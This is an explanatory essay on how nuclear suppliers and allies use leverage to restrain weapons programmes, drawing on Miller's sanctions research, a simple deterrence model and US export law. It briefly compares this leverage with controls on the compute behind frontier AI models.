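# How suppliers and security guarantors restrain dual-use weapons programmes, and how far the same leverage reaches frontier AI

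## Suppliers, guarantors and dual-use programmes

In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French firm for a plant to separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. It cancelled the deal nine months later. France had been slow to approve the project, and the United States and Canada had made their own nuclear supplies conditional on Seoul giving it up, as Choi and Lee recount in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024).

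Other states have stopped short of nuclear weapons that they could probably have built, some because a country they relied on for technology or defence objected. How often that pressure works, and under what conditions, is mostly a question about nuclear history, but it has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence because a few firms and countries supply the chips that the most capable AI systems need. Both fields have dual-use programmes, whose technology serves civilian purposes and could also produce a weapon.

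### How a civilian nuclear programme can lead to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them, even a slow one, and release more neutrons. In practice that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state that wants a bomb therefore has to manufacture the material, and both ways of doing so have a civilian use.

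Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent. The 2022 Safeguards Glossary of the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate) classes uranium below 20 per cent as "low enriched" and uranium at 20 per cent or above as "high enriched". The same kind of machine can produce both, and a country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting that a bomb requires. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, it must remove about 825 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, it must remove only about 167 more. These figures ignore the uranium-235 that a real plant loses along the way.

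Reprocessing instead extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the reactor, some of the fuel's uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. Recovering it requires dissolving the used fuel and chemically separating the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. The plutonium can go back into reactors as part of a mixed fuel, but this civilian reason for reprocessing is often weak. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, a 1975 White House staff paper for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, judged that South Korea's power programme would not need reprocessing for several years and perhaps not for the foreseeable future. It predicted that outsiders would conclude Seoul was working on a weapon.

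Making the fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear-risk grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, points out in a 2023 essay for Asterisk that knowledge of how to build the bomb did not stay secret for long, and he names high enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor. The IAEA's planning figures fit this. They estimate that a state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components, one to three weeks if it started with a pure compound such as an oxide, one to three months with used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low enriched uranium.

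These numbers apply only if the conversion plants already exist, engineers have tested the processes and the bomb's non-nuclear parts are ready. A state starting from scratch would take far longer. But once a well-prepared state has the material, outsiders have little time to act, which is why governments that want to stop a programme concentrate on the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Those plants are big, specialised and slow to build. States have often tried to buy them, or parts of them, abroad, which gives foreign suppliers some influence over the programme.

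### The treaty's bargain

The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state that joins promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. It also accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether the material stays in peaceful use.

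In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline. The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.

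The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build plants for both, stockpile material under inspection and remain in good standing, as long as it does not divert the material or start on a weapon. Robichaud describes such a state as "a screw's turn" from a bomb. Article X also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA estimates that turning separated plutonium into bomb parts takes much less time than that. A government could therefore do nearly all of the work lawfully before giving notice.

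### What inspectors can and cannot detect

Under the usual agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements, seal containers, install surveillance equipment and take environmental samples. They are looking for known tricks, such as swapping real fuel assemblies for dummies, borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, or skimming off small amounts that add up to a bomb's worth over a year. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that in 2025 his inspectors worked at over 1,400 facilities and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states.

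The agency's yardstick is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. The agency times its inspections so that a state cannot divert that much between visits without being caught.

Critics think the IAEA's significant quantities are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Adopting that figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which an agency short of money can hardly afford. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats a proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about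 eight. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the inspectors' threshold.

Undeclared sites are probably the bigger gap. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Robichaud counts about 140 states that have it in force, and the agency cannot impose it on the others. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* they accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities.

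Safeguards also provide little evidence of a government's intentions. When the IAEA works out the routes by which a state could get bomb material, it does not judge whether the state intends to take any of them. Inspectors can raise the alarm, but they have no power to stop a government, so someone else has to act on what they find. Fear of early detection may deter a government, though the IAEA calls this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

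### Leverage, and three other reasons why states hold back

Whoever restrains a dual-use programme is often a supplier or a guarantor. A supplier is a state or company that provides technology, material or services the programme needs. A guarantor is a state that has promised to help defend another, or whose arms and troops the other relies on. Either may have leverage, which is the ability to change another's choice by offering something the other depends on or threatening to withhold it. In an earlier memo to Kissinger, Lodal and Elliott described a draft cable under which the US embassy would warn Seoul that its reprocessing plans could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, including a pending loan for a power reactor, and would also offer support. The United States was both South Korea's supplier and its guarantor, while Canada was only a supplier.

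Pressure from suppliers and allies does not fully explain why so few states have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, but only nine have the bomb today. Robichaud's reading is that the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. A state that never wanted the bomb, or that lost interest for its own reasons, is not evidence that threats work. To credit leverage, one needs to know whether the state would have carried on if nobody had threatened it or offered it anything, and finding that out usually takes archives.

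Security guarantees make it harder to tell whether a state held back because of leverage or lack of interest, since it may not want a bomb because an ally protects it. The protection is leverage if the ally offered it in exchange for restraint, but if it existed anyway and the state felt safe, the case is closer to lack of interest. Alliances tend to involve some of both.

Treaty obligation is another cause of restraint, but it did not rule out the French plant. South Korea had joined the treaty by then, and in September 1975 the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the deal. Lodal and Elliott gave Kissinger a choice between using America's "special leverage" and relying on the treaty, inspections and the export controls that suppliers were then negotiating, which some in Congress regarded as "paper assurances". Pressure from the suppliers, on Seoul and on one another, ended the purchase.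 But South Korea had ratified the treaty because Canada made that a condition of selling it a reactor, so the effects of treaty obligation and supplier leverage are hard to separate.

Military attack works differently from both. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An attacker does not need the target to change its mind, only to lose its equipment. (The threat of an attack does work on the target's choices, but by promising harm, where leverage in the sense used here withholds a benefit.)

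Iran also shows that an attack can set back a country's ability to enrich uranium but leave the outside world knowing much less about the material it already has. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what became of its high enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Grossi puts the missing stock at 440 kilograms. Even at 20 per cent enrichment, the bottom of the "high" range, that would contain 88 kilograms of uranium-235, or three and a half significant quantities, and the true figure must be higher. As of November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or shown them an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned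 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### What a frontier AI model needs

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs needed to make one as data, algorithms, computing power (or "compute") and skilled people. During training, thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Staff design the algorithms, prepare the data and keep the process running. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

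Of these inputs, compute looks the most like fissile material. Data and algorithms are easy to share and hard to restrict. Chips are physical objects that a seller can count and refuse to ship. A few companies dominate the main steps in making them, and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Robichaud makes the same comparison and calls compute the most likely limiting factor for AI.

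The nuclear analogy fails for the finished product, because a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium used in one bomb can't be used in another. A developer denied chips may therefore obtain someone else's model instead. It would still need chips to run the model, but running a single copy takes far fewer than training did. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models may be dangerous while needing little compute, and chip controls would miss these.

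AI also has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. Nuclear inspectors know which materials matter and roughly how much of each is too much. In 2023, Robichaud saw no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe, and he thought it hard to tell whether a given cluster of chips was being used for good or harm. A supplier making a threat has to say what the target must stop doing, which is much harder to specify for AI.

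The leverage also depends on whether the target is a rival state's AI sector, an ally's, or a company. A rival may want foreign chips for its AI sector but does not rely on the supplier for its defence. An ally may depend on one country for both chips and security, as South Korea depended on the United States for reactors and troops. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, has no borders for a guarantor to defend. But it needs chips, data centres, money and staff, and it must obey the law where it operates, so its own government can give it orders as well as bargain with it.

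## When a threat to withhold supply works

A government under pressure from a supplier has to compare what it would keep by giving up its weapons programme with what it would risk by carrying on. The simple algebraic model below illustrates this comparison. Its numbers are invented because nobody can measure these quantities for a real government.

### A simple model of the target's choice

Let L be the value to the target of what the supplier provides, such as reactors and fuel. Let p be the chance that, if the target continues its weapons programme, the supplier detects it and cuts off supply. Let a be the chance that supply continues if the target complies. Let V be the value of the weapon to the target and q the chance that the programme succeeds, so the programme is worth qV on average.

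A target that carries on keeps its supply only if it escapes punishment, so it can expect (1 − p)L + qV. A target that stops can expect aL. Stopping is the better choice when aL is larger than (1 − p)L + qV, which rearranges to:

(p + a − 1)L > qV

Suppose L is 100, p is 0.8 and qV is 50. If a is 0.9, stopping is worth 90 and carrying on is worth 20 + 50 = 70, so the target stops. If a falls to 0.6, stopping is worth only 60 while carrying on is still worth 70, so the target carries on. It depends on the supplier as much as before and faces the same threat, but it is less sure that stopping would save its supply.

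The bracket in the formula is the chance of keeping the supply after stopping, minus the chance of keeping it after carrying on. So a fall of ten percentage points in a weakens the threat as much as the same fall in p. With a at 0.6, p would have to be above 0.9 for the threat to work. With a at 0.5, even certain punishment would not be enough. If p and a add up to 1 or less, the threat fails however dependent the target is, because the target is at least as likely to keep its supply by carrying on as by stopping.

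A supplier's p is high only if it is both likely to notice a programme and willing to punish it. A supplier that detects nine programmes in ten but punishes only half of those has a p of 0.45. With L at 100 and a at 0.9, the left side of the formula is then only 35. Rival suppliers also weaken the threat by lowering L, because a target that can buy most of the same things elsewhere loses little when one supplier stops selling.

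The model leaves a lot out. It treats a government as a single rational decision-maker, though ministries and scientists may want different things. It also omits the possibility that a cut-off slows the weapons work, which would lower q and make the threat stronger than the formula implies.

### Why the states that get punished are a misleading sample

Suppose ten states want a bomb. For each of them qV is 50, p is 0.8 and a is 0.9, so a state holds back if its L is above about 71. Seven of the states have an L of 100, so they never start. The other three buy little from the supplier and have an L of 20. For them the left side of the formula is only 14, so they start, and they continue even after the supplier catches and punishes them.

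In this example, the threat of sanctions (penalties such as cutting off trade, aid or nuclear supply) prevented seven programmes out of ten. But sanctions will look useless to anyone who counts only the cases of punishment, which are three attempts with no successes. Political scientists call this a selection effect, because the threat determined which cases there were to observe. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, compares it to judging a traffic law, which requires looking at the drivers who slow down as well as counting speeding tickets. He made the comparison in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on *Stopping the Bomb*, a 2018 book by Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College.

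The record would still show three programmes, three punishments and no surrenders if the seven dependent states had never wanted a bomb. A low success rate therefore proves neither that threats fail nor that they deter states from starting programmes. To distinguish deterrence from lack of interest, a researcher needs to find a period when the threat was weak and check whether dependent states were more willing to start programmes then.

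Punishment can still work on a state that has misjudged its situation. A state with an L of 100 that thinks p is only 0.2 will start a programme, because the left side of the formula is 10. If it then learns that p is 0.8, it should stop. A state may also expect to lose only one supplier, worth 60 to it, and then find several acting together, which raises the loss to 100. With p at 0.8 and a at 0.9, the left side rises from 42 to 70, and the state gives way.

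### Miller's evidence on sanctions

In the late 1970s the United States began to punish proliferators regularly, under new laws that made its threats more believable. This change allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) used it to test the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He also built a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

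The key variable is how much a state's economy and security depended on the United States. In the book, this dependence comes from trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. If threats deter, dependent states should have become less likely to start programmes once the threats were believable, while states with few American ties should have changed less.

Miller found that since the late 1970s sanctions had deterred states from starting weapons programmes but had been ineffective at halting those already under way. The states that still pursued the bomb were insulated and inward-looking. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) concluded that deterrence by sanctions largely explains the decline in proliferation. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes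 between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

Miller finds that once a programme had begun, American sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent, and attributes the successes to misjudgement by the target governments. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the new laws and did not expect punishment. Iraq and (for a time) Iran backed down when they faced broader international sanctions than they had expected.

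The obvious weakness in this evidence is timing, because other things besides the American laws changed in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and a few years later the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann worried that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might partly capture the effect of the treaty. Adding a variable for the years after 1970 would be problematic, because it would overlap almost completely with the variable for the years after 1976. Julia Macdonald of the University of Denver raised the same difficulty about the suppliers' group.

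Miller answered that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty already existed. Those cases show that the treaty was not enough by itself, but they don't rule out that it contributed later, when many more states had joined. In Miller's statistical model, both treaty membership and dependence on the United States reduce the odds of pursuing a bomb. He adds that some of the treaty's effect comes from American leverage, since Washington pressed other governments to ratify.

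Miller's reply about the suppliers' group is better. He says that since the late 1970s no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme, while a number of others have. The group's rules should have restrained countries of every alignment, because the Soviet Union, Japan and the major European exporters all belonged to it.

Miller's measure of dependence also mixes leverage with protection, since a state that hosts American troops may feel safe without a bomb. Comparing behaviour before and after 1976 partly addresses this problem. American troops were stationed abroad long before then, so protection could explain why dependent states changed their behaviour afterwards only if American guarantees also became more convincing at about the same time.

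The decline is also only from about a dozen new programmes to a couple, so a few doubtful cases can change its size considerably. A widely used list by the political scientist Christopher Way counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons if it took important steps towards getting them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. The list includes Australia and Egypt in the 1960s, but an American intelligence estimate of 1966 concluded that neither was seeking the bomb. Scholars also dispute whether Argentina ever wanted one. If Way is wrong about these countries, the decline was smaller.

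Macdonald pointed out that Miller often infers a threat's credibility from whether the target obeyed it. But Taiwan, for instance, might have believed the early American threats and carried on anyway, because it feared abandonment whatever it did or thought it could hide its progress. In the model's terms, an observer can't tell from a state's defiance whether it doubted the punishment, doubted the reward for stopping, or expected to escape detection. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside the target governments would have improved the book, and he blamed secrecy and language barriers for the gap.

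Jayita Sarkar, a historian then at Boston University, doubted that the United States had a consistent policy to evaluate, and listed exceptions that Washington had made for its own reasons. In 1966 it decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and after a strict export law passed in 1978, President Carter issued waivers to keep fuel going to India. She also argued that America's economic decline in the 1970s left it less able to hurt its allies. Miller conceded the exceptions but maintained that policy had changed a great deal. Before 1964 Washington rarely threatened anyone and even considered helping France get the bomb, but afterwards it made threats much more often, including against allies.

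Sarkar's examples suggest that a threat to withhold supply is less of a deterrent to a state that the supplier badly needs for some other purpose. That state can expect a waiver, even if the threat is credible to everyone else. Average results for dependent states may therefore be a poor guide to how the threat works on a strategically valuable partner.

The choice of which states to punish also skews the record. Kaplow (2015) found that states whose treaty memberships indicate stronger support for nonproliferation are less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities when they pursue weapons. These states may also be the easiest to persuade. If governments spare them, sanctions will fall mostly on the states that are hardest to persuade. A success rate of 14 per cent would then understate what sanctions could do to a typical proliferator, though it would still be a fair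 guide to their effect on the states that actually receive them.

### Whether supplying reactors restrains a country or tempts it

A supplier that wants leverage must first supply something, and nuclear supplies can help a weapons programme. Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that this danger is serious. He found that states with more peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and that nuclear power agreements in particular were associated with a higher likelihood of pursuit. The training and know-how from a civilian project make a bomb cheaper and easier to build.

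In the model, a reactor deal can raise both L and q. Suppose a is 0.9 and the deal raises L from 40 to 100 and qV from 35 to 50. If p is 0.8, the left side of the formula rises from 28, which is below qV, to 70, which is above it, so a state that would have continued its weapons programme now stops. If p is only 0.2, the left side rises from 4 to 10, which is less than the rise in qV, so the programme becomes more attractive than it was before the deal. Civilian assistance can therefore discourage or encourage a weapons programme, depending on how likely the state thinks punishment is.

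In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller tested the proliferation risk by looking at power reactors instead of agreements. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Twenty-eight such countries, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, never pursued the bomb between 1945 and 2009. He compared countries with and without energy programmes for each year from 1954 to 2000, using Way's list to date the start of each weapons programme. He also compared the countries that did pursue a bomb with one another.

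| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that led to a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
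| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which may explain why the second row appears to link reactors with weapons programmes. Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. In seven, an energy programme was associated with lower odds of starting a weapons programme, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. Even when he counted reactors under construction, the odds were only 40 per cent higher after he allowed for wealth and industry. An industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

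These results rest on very few events. Miller's percentages imply that about 15 weapons programmes started in roughly 6,200 country-years, and only one of them, Argentina's, started in a country with an operating power reactor. Pakistan started its weapons programme eleven months before its first power reactor began operating. If the reactor had begun operating a year earlier, the rate in the first row would have doubled to about 0.34 per cent, higher than the rate for countries without reactors.

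Miller admits that his tests have limited power to detect an effect. But he argues that if there were a large effect and too little data to confirm it, his estimates would usually be large and positive, with wide margins of error. Most are small and negative, which is good evidence against the view that reactors make proliferation much more likely. A modest effect in either direction would still be hard to detect with 15 cases.

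These results also depend on how individual countries are classified. Iran began building a reactor in 1975, stopped during its war with Iraq, and started its weapons programme during that war. Under Way's dates, Iran counts as having an energy programme. Without Iran, the near-significant result for reactors under construction disappears, even before controlling for wealth. Miller classifies North Korea as having no energy programme, because the reactors it built in secret had no power lines attached and an international consortium abandoned the one meant for electricity. If North Korea is counted as having one, 50 per cent of weapons programmes succeed in countries with an energy programme and about 29 per cent in countries without. That gap is not statistically significant either, and it largely vanishes or reverses with other researchers' lists.

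Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than it appears, because Fuhrmann measured agreements and Miller measured energy programmes. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began a power reactor. Such a country may have gained some training and a research reactor, and would lose little if the supplier ended the agreement. A country that gets a large share of its electricity from imported fuel would lose a great deal. Miller himself suggests this difference as the reason agreements might raise the risk of proliferation while energy programmes do not. The explanation fits the model, in which know-how without dependence raises q but raises L only slightly. It remains a conjecture, because neither finding tests it directly.

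The lower half of the table supports Miller's explanation for the weak link between reactors and bombs. Countries with energy programmes buy from foreign firms and usually accept inspectors, which gives intelligence agencies more to look at. American analysts were much less likely to underestimate these countries' weapons programmes. They weren't much more accurate overall, because they overestimated so many of the programmes, but a supplier that overestimates a programme can still deter it. Miller drew on 60 assessments of 15 countries, all from declassified documents, which governments don't release at random.

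Sweden shows how a state can gradually become dependent on a supplier. In the late 1940s it set up its nuclear energy programme partly to provide plutonium for a weapon. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the supply agreement. A plant to extract the plutonium would make no commercial sense until 1975. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper, which meant buying American fuel and accepting American inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. Miller does not claim that this was the only reason Sweden gave up on a bomb.

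Japan's dependence on foreign supply led its nuclear industry to argue for restraint. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials opposed even considering a weapon, because doing so might harm their plans to reprocess used fuel. Miller calls Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan easy cases for his argument, since all four were allies or friends of the United States.

Critics could also object that suppliers refuse reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them, which would make reactors look safer than they are. But Miller found just two attempts to prevent construction, in Libya and Iran, and only the Libyan one succeeded. Another objection is that governments that choose nuclear power may be less interested in weapons. Miller controlled for rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies, but researchers can't assign reactors at random, and he concedes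 that he can't rule this objection out.

A state determined to build a bomb may avoid the civilian route altogether. After Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq could have a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon provided a sizeable reactor. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme. A state that avoids foreign reactor sellers lowers both L and p, so suppliers have leverage mainly over the countries that worry them least.

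A country held back by its dependence on suppliers may still get close to a weapon. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring a bomb, and fifteen of them had energy programmes. Miller reasonably counts this as success, since a country without bombs cannot start a nuclear war. But a country with such a plant has less to fear from a supplier's threat to cut it off, because it can make some of its own material.

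### Punishing states that have complied

South Africa built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Many of the governments imposing the sanctions also objected to apartheid, and Miller reports that South African leaders believed giving up the bomb would not get the sanctions lifted. That belief gave them a reason to ignore the sanctions that did not depend on how severe they were. In the model, it corresponds to a very low a.

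The United States has since created the same problem for itself, Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Iraq dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, yet crippling sanctions stayed in place. In 2003 an American-led invasion, based largely on the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active, overthrew Saddam Hussein. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, but in 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, although the evidence showed that Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear agreement.

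North Korea is a less clear example. A 1994 agreement froze its plutonium programme for eight years, but the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised in that time. North Korea then secretly began to enrich uranium, and the United States abandoned the deal. Each side could say the other had cheated, though in Miller's account the American delays came first.

A government considering whether to disarm wants to know whether it will be safe and keep its trade afterwards, and a dispute over something else can deprive it of both. NATO's campaign against Libya arguably broke no nuclear bargain, since Libya's old weapons programmes were not the reason for the attack, but that distinction hardly matters to a government making this decision. For the same reason, a supplier with many complaints against a country will find it hard to offer a believable reward for settling one of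 them.

Iraq's experience suggests a further problem: a state may stop its weapons programme and still fail to convince anyone that it has. Miller's 2017 data show a high rate of American overestimates, but all of those assessments concerned countries that were pursuing weapons, so they don't show how often analysts would wrongly accuse a country that had stopped. Still, a supplier prone to overestimating will sometimes punish compliance by mistake, and a target that expects this has less reason to comply.

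Steps that make a government's threats believable can also make it harder to believe that the government will hold back once the target complies. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls this underlying problem the assurance dilemma. If a legislature made sanctions automatic and very hard to remove, for example, p might rise from 0.8 to 0.95 but a might fall from 0.9 to 0.5. With L at 100, the left side of the formula would fall from 70 to 45. The target in the original example would then carry on, even though it would almost certainly be punished.

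Rewards can fail for a similar reason. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe of Vanderbilt University argued that an offered benefit is the mirror image of a sanction and should work under corresponding conditions. He thought American offers did not persuade France to stop because it expected the benefits either way. A reward gives the target a reason to stop only if the target believes that stopping will bring the reward and continuing will forfeit it. Miller replied that he had never claimed rewards were less effective in general.

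It is uncertain how much broken promises have weakened later threats. Miller's four examples are all American adversaries, and in the commentary he doesn't identify a government that kept its programme because of what happened to one of them. The damage is probably smaller for allies, since a supplier usually has its own commercial and military reasons to keep supplying an ally that complies. Miller's evidence also suggests that sanctions deter allies best. For an adversary that buys little from the United States, both L and a are low, and even broad international sanctions may not make up for that.

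Domestic politics partly determines whether American promises outlast the president who makes them. Bell (2023) attributes the long-term credibility of US nonproliferation deals to political consensus within the United States. Elizabeth Saunders, introducing the roundtable, took the Iran withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it has become to drop a commitment made by a president of the other party. Miller's proposals for CNAS therefore start with Congress. He would consult it more closely on each deal and perhaps let it vote to disapprove, so that fewer members try to undo the deal later. He would also speed up sanctions relief, use government export credits to help trade resume, and sometimes lift sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. Lifting those unrelated sanctions would reduce US leverage in other disputes, including any over human rights or terrorism.

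## Nuclear cooperation agreements, fuel and export rules

A country that buys an American reactor gives the United States several chances to stop the project, some decades after the sale. Most of these chances provide much less leverage if another country will sell the same thing. The main exporters have tried since the 1970s to agree on common rules, but they have sometimes set the rules aside when a sale or a partner mattered more.

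### From the agreement to the used fuel

American companies may not export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel until the buyer's government has a framework agreement with Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). This is usually called a 123 agreement, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets its terms. The Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group, lists nine conditions that the law attaches. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material with no connection to the United States. It must also promise to guard American supplies properly, never use them for weapons or any other military purpose, and not pass them on without permission. The United States gets the right to demand its goods back and a consent right, which lets it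 approve or refuse later uses of what it supplied, such as enrichment or reprocessing.

The consent right covers American material and equipment and whatever the partner makes with them. The partner does not need American consent to enrich uranium from elsewhere in a plant it has built itself. The nine conditions therefore do not prevent a second, domestically developed programme, and neither does the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

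The president can exempt an agreement from a condition, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An ordinary agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless both houses pass a resolution to block it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of each house. Until the agreement takes effect, Washington can withhold everything it would allow. But the customer has usually spent little by then and can still buy from another seller.

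Each export then needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent American regulator. If the commission refuses, the president can authorise the export anyway, and Congress can try to overturn that decision. Congress can also make licences harder to get after an agreement is in force. The Arms Control Association notes that it did this with China by requiring the president to certify that Beijing was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions. The agreement dated from 1985, and no president made the certification until 1998.

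A running reactor needs new fuel every year or two, when operators typically replace between a quarter and a half of the core. Fuel assemblies have to fit the reactor's design, and a new manufacturer may need years to qualify a substitute, so a fuel cut-off is a serious threat to a country that gets much of its electricity from nuclear power. But a cut-off takes effect slowly, and a customer can protect itself by stockpiling a few years' worth of fuel. The United States is also not in a strong position to threaten one. The Arms Control Association describes American civilian enrichment capacity as very limited and says the country has trouble meeting its own needs.

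Consent rights matter most for used fuel. A large power reactor discharges at least 20 tonnes of it a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium. That is 200 kilograms, or 25 of the IAEA's significant quantities, although the mix of plutonium isotopes is awkward for a weapon designer. A customer needs American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel or any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor. Washington sometimes gives this consent in advance, as it did for Japan's civilian reprocessing. This lets the customer plan, but the supplier gives up most of its chance to refuse later.

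The last lever is the United States' right, under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, to demand the return of material and equipment if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. The United States could hardly use this right in practice. *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of scholars' comments from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, calls it unrealistic to expect a government that has just broken the agreement to return anything. The United States also could not remove a working reactor or intensely radioactive fuel without the owner's help.

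American leverage is probably greatest midway through the process, when the customer has spent heavily but does not yet have everything it needs. South Korea was at that stage in 1975, when its American reactor loan was still pending.

### The American laws of the 1970s

Miller compares the periods before and after a group of laws that Congress passed between 1976 and 1978. These laws reduced the president's discretion over whether to punish a proliferator.

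The Symington amendment of 1976 cuts off American economic and military aid to countries that import or export enrichment technology. The recipient can avoid this by accepting safeguards on all its nuclear material and agreeing to put the enrichment plant under multilateral management where possible. The Glenn amendment of 1977 applies the same penalty to trade in reprocessing technology, without that exemption. It also applies to any state that explodes a nuclear device, other than the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

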